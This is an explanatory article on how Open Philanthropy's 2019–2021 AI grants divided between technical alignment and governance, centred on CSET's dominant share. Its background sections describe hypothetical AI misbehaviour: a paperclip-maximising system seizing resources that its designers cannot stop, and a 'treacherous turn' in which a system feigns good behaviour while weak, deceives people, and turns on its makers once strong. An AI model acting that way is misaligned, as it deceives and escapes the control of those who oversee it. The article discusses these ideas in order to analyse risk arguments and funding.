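# How Open Philanthropy divided its 2019 to 2021 AI grants between technical alignment and governance

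## The funder, the two kinds of work and the claimed shift

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, was the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) between 2019 and 2021. It supported both technical work, which tries to make AI systems themselves behave safely, and governance work, which concerns the norms, policies, laws and institutions around them. Governance received about 68% of the money, on a tally of the published grants. Almost all of that went to one think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and without CSET the governance share falls to about 13%. The total is therefore weak evidence for the claim that concern was generally moving away from AI systems with the wrong goals and towards what people and states might do with AI.

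### Who gave the money

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. According to Karnofsky's *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017), in 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, which worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. By then the two had little in common. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them to donors of every size, while the new organisation advised a few major philanthropists and looked for important, neglected and tractable causes, with what Karnofsky called "comfort with debatable judgment calls".

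The company that employed most of the grantmaking staff did not make grants itself. The staff investigated possible recipients and recommended grants, which another body paid. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page lists the usual payers as the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds (accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor directs gifts) and two affiliated bodies, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and Open Philanthropy Advisors. Tuna and Moskovitz provided most of the money and covered the operating costs. Both sat on the company's board, which Tuna chaired. Good Ventures has no full-time staff of its own and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. Its grants generally appear in both its own database and Open Philanthropy's, so adding the two lists together counts much of the money twice.

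Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion, and that it began working seriously with other donors in 2024. Many outsiders had treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as one organisation, which *The story behind our new name* calls "a fair assumption given where we started". The assumption is roughly right for 2019 to 2021, when Open Philanthropy's staff chose the AI grants and the money came mostly from Tuna and Moskovitz.

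That staff had been funding AI safety since 2015. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in the post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year and a larger "bet" than any other focus area, though not necessarily in money. He was interested in "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined roughly as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition specifies the size of the effect but leaves open whether the danger comes from the machines, their owners or competition between governments.

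The focus area, the heading under which the funder files its grants, was equally broad. It was called "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and later "Navigating Transformative AI". Open Philanthropy's introductory page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed risks from "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects", any of which could plausibly be a global catastrophe. The funder wanted to support technical research that could reduce the risk of accidents, and strategic and policy work that could prepare society for major advances. A later version of the page kept this wording and added a count of more than 240 grants and $370 million. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had changed the last item on the list of risks to "drastic societal change" and left misuse and accidents unchanged. None of these versions ranks the risks or puts accidents first, so a governance grant needed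 no change in the official description of the programme.

### Kinds of work and kinds of risk

Technical work covers research, training and field-building aimed at making AI systems behave safely. In research on adversarial robustness, for example, researchers look for inputs that make a model fail, such as an image with a few altered pixels, and then try to build models that withstand them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, the funder's review of that year, mentions several grants for such research "as a means to improve AI safety". The same sentence also mentions continued support for CSET and for the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a technical research centre at Berkeley. The funder's annual highlights put both kinds of work under one heading.

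Open Philanthropy's own definition of governance covers local and global "norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions". Research, advice and training on any of these count as governance work. A typical example is the grant of $2,537,600 over two years that Open Philanthropy recommended to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for research and bringing new people into the field.

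The kinds of risk are distinct from the kinds of work. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, retold the standard toy example, in which the owner of a paperclip factory gives a superintelligent machine the goal of maximising paperclip production. The machine takes over the world's resources and turns them into paperclips, and its designers cannot stop it because it is too capable.

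Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave the example of "deepfakes", which are realistic synthetic video or audio. A criminal could use them for automated phishing, or a political operative could use them for disruption.

Structural risk, the least familiar of the terms, is harm that arises because AI changes the incentives and relations between actors, without any single malicious actor or faulty system being responsible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack if enough of its missiles and submarines would survive a first strike for it to strike back. If AI made it much easier to find those submarines by processing surveillance data, a government that feared losing its deterrent would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The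 resulting war might involve no AI weapons, and every AI system might have worked as designed.

Writers often say "accident" where others say "misalignment", but "accident" is the broader term. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to mean any harm from a system that behaves in an unintended way, and their typical example is a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misalignment covers only the accidents in which the system has the wrong goal.

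Real cases can also fit more than one category, as when an accident has structural causes. Investigators found that an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. In the discussion under a later post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent harms somewhere between accident and misuse, while the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought "accident" was a natural word even for failures that people blame on a company. Since people in the field disagreed about how to classify such events, grants are unlikely to sort cleanly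 by the risk they address.

### The argument that people were moving away from

The early case for worrying about AI came mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, who had worked on the question at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed that case in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He found that Bostrom's book focused on the alignment problem, assumed that superintelligent AI would arrive through a sudden jump in one system's capabilities, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

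Much of the argument depends on the jump in capabilities. The jump would give one system a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could resist it. It would rule out learning by trial and error, because there would be no second chance after the first serious failure. It would also allow a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. One respondent to the essay explained that a treacherous turn requires the jump because, if capabilities grew gradually, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first and fail, which would warn their makers.

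By 2019 a number of people had stopped relying on the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In his survey of the arguments, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo listed Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano among those who doubted that AI would improve so fast and so discontinuously. Eric Drexler and Shah had disputed a different assumption, that an advanced AI would be an agent that maximises expected utility.

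Adamczewski sorted the newer arguments into two groups. The first still centred on misalignment. Christiano and Katja Grace argued that companies might deploy AI systems throughout the economy before anyone had solved alignment, and that human values would then gradually lose influence over events. The second group concerned risks unrelated to alignment: people might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, or competition might erode what people value. Adamczewski noted that most of the newer arguments were less detailed than the old one, and that the risks in the second group were rarely existential.

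An obvious objection to the gradual version of the misalignment argument is that people could fix misaligned systems while those systems were still weak. The same respondent was not satisfied with this answer, because early misalignment might be easy to see but hard to fix, and companies might keep using a system that was "aligned enough" for its work at that level of capability. Another reply described a scenario in which decades of worsening accidents and bitter political disputes over what to do still ended in catastrophe.

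### Garfinkel's doubts and the structural perspective

Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, had raised similar doubts in a 2018 talk in London at EA Global, an effective altruism (EA) conference. Open Philanthropy was the EA movement's leading grantmaker. Garfinkel estimated that only about 5% of its grants then went to AI, but AI was becoming more prominent in the movement's career advice and conversation.

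The talk distinguished three reasons for working on AI. The first was instability, such as a war between great powers or a collapse of domestic institutions. The second was lock-in, where a decision about AI has effects that nobody can later reverse. The third was accidents, including the existential kind in Bostrom's book. Garfinkel complained that the published case for accident risk was small, relied on abstract concepts and toy examples, and mostly came before the rise of deep learning. In the paperclip story, a system first becomes capable and then receives a goal, but in machine learning, loosely speaking, developers use feedback to direct a system's behaviour while it becomes more capable. Machines had also learned to recognise faces, a skill no programmer can write down exactly, so it was not obvious that human preferences were too subtle for them to learn.

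Garfinkel was about as critical of the alternatives. He argued that researchers had barely studied whether AI would be destabilising, and that a mid-sized war might have no effect on the very long run. He still rated AI safety and AI governance, taken together, well above most other areas, because both had plausible routes to lasting influence and few people worked on them.

The talk became a reference point for the claimed shift because Garfinkel warned in it about "justification drift". He said that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, it should suspect itself of motivated reasoning. Asked whether this was happening, he said that he himself had begun with existential accidents and now gave relatively more weight to instability. He added that he had spoken to technical researchers who had given up on the idea of a single massive jump but were still quite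 concerned about existential accidents. In July 2020 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a long interview with him, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). It covered political instability and lock-in first, then the alignment problem, and then Bostrom's argument and the "brain in a box", the picture of one system that leaps far ahead of everything else.

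Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who approached the question from political science, argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents limits attention to the last link in a causal chain, the person who did wrong or the machine that failed. They pointed to one reading of the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. To recognise a structural risk, they suggested asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made much difference to the danger. If not, better engineers and stricter penalties will do little, and the remedy has to be coordinated through domestic regulation and shared international norms or institutions.

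This is an argument for more governance work, and Dafoe and Zwetsloot were well placed to make it. Dafoe directed GovAI, which later received governance grants from Open Philanthropy, and Zwetsloot was a research fellow at Georgetown, the home of CSET. But they asked analysts to "complement" the study of misuse and accidents with the study of structure, not to care less about accidents.

### Two claims, and why grants look like a test

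The texts of 2018 to 2020 leave little doubt that the arguments for worrying about AI became more varied. Their only evidence for the separate claim that priorities moved away from misalignment is one man's account of his own change of emphasis. A good deal in them points the other way, since Christiano, Grace and the technical researchers Garfinkel had spoken to all still worried about misalignment, though for revised reasons.

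A commenter replying to Adamczewski suggested how the first claim could be true without the second. The commenter wrote that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that the difference might be that the community now counted them as members. If ten researchers who all worry about misalignment are joined by ten who worry about war, misalignment falls from all of the group's concern to half of it, even though nobody has changed their mind. *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a talk by Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, fits this reading. Dewey began with "strategic risks", those that come from how powerful actors respond to the prospect of advanced AI, because the effective altruism community had emphasised them less. Newcomers who focused on these risks could close that gap without existing members changing their minds.

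Another commenter on the essay thought that many people had always put the chance of a sudden jump below 50%, perhaps far below, and prepared for it because the stakes were so high. Such people could agree with much of the criticism of the idea and carry on with the same work.

Grants look like a way to settle the second claim. An essay takes an afternoon or a month to write, whereas a funder that gives a million dollars to one group cannot give the same million to another. Grants have dates and amounts, and Open Philanthropy published its reasons for many of them. The years 2019 to 2021 come right after Garfinkel's talk. Because the funder's own description linked technical research to accidents, and strategic and policy work to society's preparedness, it is natural to sort the grants by kind of work and read the result as a ranking of what the funder feared most.

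The test can go wrong at that last inference. For example, a rule requiring companies to test their systems for hidden goals before release is governance work against misalignment, while making a model resist manipulation by criminals is technical work against misuse. A category's share of funding can also fall while the amount it receives grows, as with the ten newcomers. The funder chose causes for neglectedness and tractability as well as importance, so a large grant may mean that someone capable was ready to spend the money. Garfinkel estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people in the field were working with the very long term in view, so one such opportunity could greatly change a year's total.

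Open Philanthropy wrote in 2024 that it had no "institutional view" on AI, and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. Grantees are an even poorer guide to the funder's motives. According to *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, relatively few people who work on AI governance share its focus on transformative AI. A grantee might spend the money on export controls or the supply of engineers, while the programme officer who recommended the grant had transformative AI in mind.

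## Listing the grants and sorting them

Open Philanthropy's grant records do not label awards as technical or governance work. Anyone calculating the shares has to decide which awards to include, how much of each to count, and which category each belongs in. The records do not fully settle any of these choices, so two careful people could reach different totals.

### What the databases record

Open Philanthropy's online database lists each grant's title, recipient organisation, focus area, amount and date. One entry from late 2021 is a $1,500,000 grant to Stanford University for "AI Alignment Research (2021)", in the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Each grant has a page about its purpose, often only two or three sentences long. Many of these pages carry a notice that the grant investigator, the staff member who examined the proposal, reviewed the text but did not write it,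 and that the recipient's staff also reviewed it. Because these descriptions are public and both sides reviewed them, they may leave out some of what the investigator hoped for.

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* has nearly the same fields, but a grant there can have several topics. For example, the 2021 class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supports PhD students in machine learning, appears under both "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Searching only for the broader topic would return pandemic grants along with AI grants.

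The tally starts with the grants under the AI heading in Open Philanthropy's database that have award dates from January 2019 to December 2021. Good Ventures' list serves only to check amounts and headings.

### Amounts that do not match

Good Ventures lists two grants totalling $8,790,000 to Redwood Research, a new institution for alignment research, while Open Philanthropy lists four totalling $9,420,000. Neither site explains the $630,000 difference. Open Philanthropy's text seems to be the later version, because it says Redwood's research aims to reduce "global catastrophic risks", the name the funder later used for a group of focus areas, where Good Ventures has "improve the long-run future". Open Philanthropy probably added two awards to an existing entry, although another donor may have paid for them.

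Open Philanthropy sometimes updates a grant amount without giving the earlier figure. For example, it lists its 2021 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) as $11,955,246 over five years and notes only that it updated the amount in April 2024, so a reader cannot tell whether the grant grew or shrank. A copy of the list made in 2022 would therefore show a different amount from one made in 2025, even if both were copied accurately.

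Good Ventures lists the 2021 fellowship class at $1,300,000, but Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* puts it at about $1,000,000 over five years. Open Philanthropy calls this an estimate because tuition costs and exchange rates could change. Its list of all the fellowship classes also gives the lower figure. The 2021 class page refers to four researchers but profiles five. If one fellow withdrew, that would explain both discrepancies, since $1.3 million for five people is $260,000 each, and four fellows at that rate would cost $1.04 million. Neither funder confirms that a fellow withdrew.

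Open Philanthropy also changed the amounts of smaller awards. Longterm Wiki, a separate site that reproduces many of the grant texts, lists $540,000 in *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* for a consultancy's report on how the US Department of Defense should test deep learning systems. Open Philanthropy updated that amount in October 2020, November 2020 and May 2021. It at first published no total for its AI policy scholarships because some applicants were still waiting to hear from graduate schools. It later adjusted the figure to account for $700 returned in September 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*.

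The tally uses Open Philanthropy's most recent amount for each grant. A figure revised in 2024 partly reflects a decision made after 2021, so it is imperfect evidence of what the funder wanted in 2021. The amounts first announced would be better evidence, but pages such as CHAI's no longer show them. Using original amounts for some grants and revised amounts for others would make the list harder to interpret.

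When a grant has more than one funder, sources can list different amounts for it. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750 for a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment. MIRI announced the same grant as $7,703,750 over two years. The difference is the $1,460,000 that Open Philanthropy expected to provide through a new partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Open Philanthropy then decided against the partnership, but other funders supplied the money, so MIRI received the full amount. Good Ventures' figure correctly records what Good Ventures paid, but the tally counts all $7.70 million because it measures what Open Philanthropy's staff chose to support.

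MIRI's announcement also shows why recipients' own accounts are a poor starting point. Its total of $4.38 million a year for two years includes about $1.06 million that MIRI was due to receive in 2020 as the second half of a 2019 grant. A list built from such statements would count that $1.06 million twice, once in 2020 and once in the 2019 award.

### Headings that differ or change

In March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a $147,180 contract with the forecasting company Hypermind for forecasts on AI development. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists the contract under the AI focus area. Open Philanthropy's page of the same title lists it under "Forecasting", but its text still places the contract within "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Most likely, Open Philanthropy moved the contract to a newer heading without rewriting the text.

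The funder made a second contract with Hypermind in the same month, worth $121,124, for an AI forecasting tournament with the prediction platform Metaculus. This contract is also classified in two ways. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* places it under AI, while Open Philanthropy labels it "Forecasting". Anyone who filters Open Philanthropy's database by the AI heading will miss both contracts.

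Some headings have disappeared. Good Ventures lists an August 2021 grant of $30,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) under "Longtermism", which is not in the later menu of focus areas on Open Philanthropy's site. Longterm Wiki puts the AI programme's newest name, "Navigating Transformative AI", before texts that still use the old name.

The tally includes a grant if either its focus-area field or the text of its page places it in the AI programme, so both Hypermind contracts stay in.

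### AI work under other headings

Some AI spending did not appear under the AI heading in any version. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operating costs. FHI was an important centre for studying AI risk, but it also studied other threats. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* lists the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A year earlier the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach organisation, received $176,000 under "Global Catastrophic Risks". According to Longterm Wiki, that money was meant for educational materials specifically about AI risk.

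Open Philanthropy also sometimes listed similar grants under different headings. In late 2021 it listed a $246,564 policy fellowship at Georgetown University under AI, and $483,880 of policy fellowships at the University of Maryland under "Global Catastrophic Risks". That broader heading also included $250,275 for high-school courses on neural networks, listed under the organiser's name, Bit by Bit Coding.

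The tally leaves these grants out because Open Philanthropy did not count them in its AI programme. The FHI, Future of Life Institute, Maryland and Bit by Bit Coding grants come to about $1.3 million, less than 1% of the provisional total of $161 million. The case for excluding the grants to 80,000 Hours is weaker, since 80,000 Hours steered people towards AI careers as well as other causes. But only part of that money concerned AI, and Open Philanthropy has not published how much.

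Including every grant to a well-known AI organisation can overstate AI funding. In August 2021 CSET received $38,920,000 in general support under AI, and also $3,330,000 for a biosecurity project. Adding up all of CSET's grants would count the biosecurity project as AI governance.

Lists organised by recipient can also omit grants to individuals, because the organisation field in Open Philanthropy's database is blank for many of them. One example is a $165,257 grant to Peter McIntyre for community-building projects. The AI grants to individuals include the policy scholarships and $15,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a paper by Andrew Lohn on the robustness of machine learning models. The tally therefore uses grant titles, not the organisation field.

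Open Philanthropy typically does not publish pages for contracts, so nobody outside the funder can list them all. The WestExec and Hypermind pages are both labeled as exceptions. *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 forum post that surveys funders in the field, has the same limitation. Its figures for Open Philanthropy cover only public grants, and the total of the nonpublic ones is unknown. All the shares are therefore based on published grants only.

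### Muehlhauser's estimates

The closest thing to an official classification is a table that Luke Muehlhauser published in December 2020, in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy and had investigated the Lohn, WestExec and scholarship grants. His table lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that Open Philanthropy made at least partly for their hoped-for impact on AI governance. He sorted them into three bands by his estimate of what fraction of each grant effectively supported governance rather than the recipient's other work.

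| Estimated share for governance | Grants, 2015–2020 | Of which 2019–2020 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 22 | 15 | CSET (2019), WestExec (2020), Lohn (2020) |
| 35% to 90% | 4 | 0 | AI Impacts (2016 and 2018), OpenAI (2017) |
| Under 35% | 11 | 4 | 80,000 Hours (2019 and 2020), FHI renewal (2020) |

Muehlhauser warned that the estimates "are just guesses" and had no official role in budgeting. He chose the cutoffs of 35% and 90% for convenience. He said he had to guess because a grant to OpenAI might support both governance and technical alignment, and a grant to FHI might support work on several catastrophic risks, with a "typically unknown" portion going to AI governance.

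Muehlhauser's guesses still deserve more weight than an outsider's, because he had recommended some of the grants himself and knew what the funder wanted from them. The ratings for 2019 and 2020 are also fairly clear-cut, since every grant is rated either above 90% or below 35%. All four grants in the middle band date from 2016 to 2018, when the funder more often supported governance as one part of a mixed programme.

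Even the top band leaves some uncertainty when a grant is very large, because a rating of over 90% allows for almost 10% of other work. If that applied to all of CSET's $101.9 million, the other work could come to about $10 million, more than Redwood Research received.

The table also does not identify technical grants. A rating under 35% means that most of the money went to something other than AI governance. For 80,000 Hours, that was largely careers advice, and for FHI it included research on other risks. Subtracting Muehlhauser's governance grants from the total and counting the rest as technical would therefore overstate technical work, unless the list were first limited to grants under the AI heading.

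The table stops in 2020, so the 2021 grants need to be rated separately. Most of the governance money takes little judgement to rate because it went to recipients already in the table with ratings above 90%. CSET's August grant, the $2,537,600 for GovAI, $291,214 for the Wilson Center's AI policy training and $101,187 for work on militarised AI at the Center for a New American Security total $41.85 million. The Georgetown fellowship, the two Hypermind contracts, a grant for AI standards and another for the AI Index need new decisions, but they total only about $620,000.

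### Sorting by recipient or by purpose

The quickest method is to label each organisation once and apply that label to all its grants. It is easy to repeat and works well for specialised organisations. Redwood Research's grants count as technical and CSET's as governance under any sorting method. It also avoids relying on descriptions that the funder wrote and the recipients reviewed.

Sorting grants by recipient fails for universities. In July 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $25,000 for work on AI standards at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and Good Ventures lists the recipient as the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley also houses CHAI, whose $11.96 million grant is plainly technical. If Berkeley gets only one label, it has to be technical, so the standards grant counts as technical too. Sorting by purpose counts that grant as governance, because standards are norms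 for how people build and use AI.

The same problem arises with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which has grants in both categories. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Madry's research there on adversarial robustness, and Muehlhauser's table lists an MIT grant for Neil Thompson in the top governance band.

The recipient of a grant can also be unclear. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* describes a $450,000 grant to GovAI that passed through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Muehlhauser's table lists what appears to be the same grant under FHI, where GovAI was then based. A compiler could therefore record the recipient as a governance centre (GovAI), an institute for several kinds of catastrophic risk (FHI) or an organisation that mainly helps other groups (BERI). Under any of these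 names, the grant's purpose was to bring two senior researchers and a postdoc to GovAI.

Sorting grants by purpose means looking beyond their subject. Lohn's $15,000 paper was about the robustness of machine learning in safety-critical systems, which is a technical subject and sounds much like Madry's research. But Muehlhauser rated the Lohn grant as over 90% governance because, as his post explains, he hoped it would make people more aware of how difficult it is to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems. Madry's grant paid for research to make models more robust, while Lohn's was meant to inform people who might rely on them. The much larger WestExec contract belongs with Lohn's grant under governance because its report, though about testing deep learning systems, proposed changes to the Defense Department's policy, process and funding.

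The tally therefore sorts by purpose, in this order:

1. A grant that Muehlhauser rated above 90% counts as governance.
2. For other grants in the AI programme, the stated purpose decides, with governance and technical work defined as before. Research on how AI is likely to develop counts as governance.
3. General support follows the recipient's main work.
4. Each grant counts in full on one side.

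The last step loses some detail because it assigns each mixed grant wholly to one side. The alternative is to split each mixed grant by percentage, but for most of them the only available figure for governance's share is a range from 35% to 90%. On a $100,000 grant, that is between $35,000 and $90,000.

### The hard cases

The tally counts general support for AI Impacts, a small group that researches how AI is likely to develop, as governance. Muehlhauser named research on how AI may develop, and on which capabilities could have the largest effects, as one of the funder's governance priorities, though his middle band leaves unclear whether most of the money supported governance. Longterm Wiki reproduces the text of an earlier grant for AI Impacts, awarded in 2018 and therefore outside the period, which provided $100,000 over two years for work on "strategic questions related to potential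 risks from advanced artificial intelligence". That grant was paid through MIRI, so sorting by the organisation that received the payment would make it technical.

The AI Index, a Stanford project that publishes data on trends in AI, counts as governance by the same reasoning. Good Ventures lists a $78,000 grant for it in September 2021. The data mainly informs people who make decisions about AI. Safety researchers may use it too, but measuring progress does not make a system safer. Stanford's $1.5 million for alignment research counts as technical.

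The list includes the two Hypermind forecasting contracts because they were about AI and their pages place them in the AI programme. They count as governance. The list excludes a grant of $7,993,780 over two years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in September 2021 for two forecasting platforms at the University of Maryland. That grant was almost thirty times the combined value of the Hypermind contracts. Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms* describes the platforms as a resource to help answer policymakers' questions and does not mention AI. Policymakers could ask the forecasters about AI, but they could equally ask about wars or epidemics.

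Machine learning security is the study of how attackers can manipulate AI systems and how to stop them. It could arguably be grouped with governance, because the danger comes from malicious people and the results may shape security standards. The work can also be quite different from alignment theory. For example, Open Philanthropy supported a $150,000 project at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning to classify known attacks and analyse the risks in the design of machine learning systems.

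Open Philanthropy's reason for funding security research was technical, however. Explaining an earlier gift of $100,000 for such research at Stanford, it wrote that the work "probes worst-case performance of learned models", and called it a promising way to ensure that models do the right thing in general. A model that an attacker can fool may also fail in other unfamiliar situations. Security research therefore counts as technical, as does work on adversarial robustness, such as the $730,000 project that Open Philanthropy lists at the University of Washington.

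The fellowship for PhD students is easier to classify. Open Philanthropy gave the fellows a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable, and one of the 2021 fellows studied the incentives that decision-making systems create. But all the fellows were training as machine learning researchers, so the tally counts the whole fellowship as technical.

General support for BERI is the hardest grant to classify with confidence. BERI works with many research groups, so its name is little guide to what a given grant paid for. In July 2021 it received $70,000 for a contest in which participants built AI systems that learn from human feedback inside the video game Minecraft, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MineRL BASALT Competition*. Later that year it received $195,000 for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and $451,571 for a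 biosecurity collaboration. In 2020 it had also passed $450,000 on to GovAI. Unrestricted money could have helped any of these projects. The tally counts it as technical because the contest and SERI MATS, the two AI projects for which BERI received money in its own name in 2021, were both technical, but someone who gave more weight to the GovAI grant could reasonably classify it differently.

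## Where the governance money went

CSET received $101.92 million from Open Philanthropy's AI programme between 2019 and 2021, about 93% of the tally's governance total. GovAI, the next largest recipient, received just under $3 million. The other $4.9 million went to more than a dozen think tanks, universities, companies and individuals.

### The grant that created CSET

The first of CSET's three AI grants, $55 million over five years, paid for its launch. Open Philanthropy made the award in January 2019, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. CSET was to give officials, journalists and others nonpartisan technical analysis of new technologies and their effects on security, beginning with AI. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the centre's main goals: to assess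 technological developments around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers; to write reports and briefings with practical policy options; and to prepare staff and students for important policy jobs.

Open Philanthropy's case for the grant relied heavily on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny. He had been an Assistant Director of National Intelligence and run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research organisation. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny and concluded that they respected him and thought him well informed. It also believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Matheny had worked for many years in global health and co-founded New Harvest,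 a charity that supports research on making meat and other animal products without animals.

Most of the founding team came from government or security studies. William Hannas had been a senior analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. None of the seven team members Open Philanthropy profiled came from technical alignment research, which is unsurprising for a group that would advise officials on security.

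Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more frequent demands for action if AI kept progressing quickly. Their decisions about funding or regulation could then do a great deal of good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore funded a group that could advise officials when those decisions arose. It called the grant the best chance it expected for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of in the field.

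Open Philanthropy also agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, that people in national security often focus too much on technological superiority. A country can lead the world in AI and still suffer a serious accident or enter an arms race. CSET's work on foreign technology could have made this problem worse, because officials who regularly read about Chinese progress in AI might care even more about staying ahead. Open Philanthropy did not mention this risk in its published reservations.

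Open Philanthropy published several reservations about the grant. It thought that useful advice on emerging technologies is hard to give, and that the grant might be too early because so little was known about the risks of advanced AI. It also worried that the attention CSET drew to AI and security might prompt governments to regulate AI prematurely, which could do harm, though it was somewhat reassured by its belief that CSET shared this caution. It expected CSET, like any new organisation, to run into unforeseen problems, and it wrote that if Matheny left, it would have to reconsider its support for CSET's future plans.

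Open Philanthropy went ahead with the grant because of its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts many failures for a few very large successes. It acknowledged that the grant was large by its own standards and said that a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. Even with this grant, its annual spending on AI risk remained below its spending on global health or scientific research.

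### The two grants of 2021

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021, when the original grant still had about three years to run. This was general support, which CSET could spend on any of its work, and Open Philanthropy did not state a term. In August it added $38.92 million over three years, also as general support. It described both grants as additions to the original funding, "particularly" for CSET's work on security and AI. This was a preference, so CSET could still study other technologies, but the tally counts all the money as AI governance.

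Matheny was still the director when Open Philanthropy described the January grant, but Murdick had replaced him by the time CSET announced the larger increase. Open Philanthropy had said it would reconsider if Matheny left, but after he did, it made its second-largest AI governance grant of the period. Its short description of the August grant does not discuss the change of director. Murdick had belonged to the founding team, and CSET now had a record to judge, so one person's departure probably mattered less than it would have in 2019.

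CSET put the increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than the August grant in the AI programme. The difference is almost certainly the $3.33 million biosecurity grant, which Good Ventures also dates to August 2021. Together the two grants come to $42.25 million, which CSET seems to have rounded down. Open Philanthropy recommended the three-year biosecurity grant for a CSET project on dual-use research in the biosciences, meaning research that people could use for good or harm, and a different investigator, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, handled it.

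CSET also said the increase brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The grant records are consistent with this, since the three AI grants and the biosecurity money total $105.25 million.

The 2025 end date does not quite fit the published terms. Five years from January 2019 ends in January 2024, and three years from August 2021 ends in August 2024. The three-year term most likely began some months after the award. Open Philanthropy did not publish a start date, so anyone dividing CSET's money by year has to assume one.

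### What CSET had produced by 2021

CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports when it announced the increase. The White House, the National Security Commission on AI and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had cited its research, as had think tanks including the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute. Former staff had moved to the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress, and some current staff were fellows in the executive and legislative branches.

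These figures come from CSET's own announcement celebrating its success, but outsiders could check them. They show that CSET had met two of its original goals within about two and a half years, because it was writing for policymakers and its staff were moving into government. They are weaker evidence of influence on policy, since a government report can cite a study for a single statistic, and Matheny's seat on the National Security Commission on AI may have made the commission more familiar with CSET's work than other bodies were.

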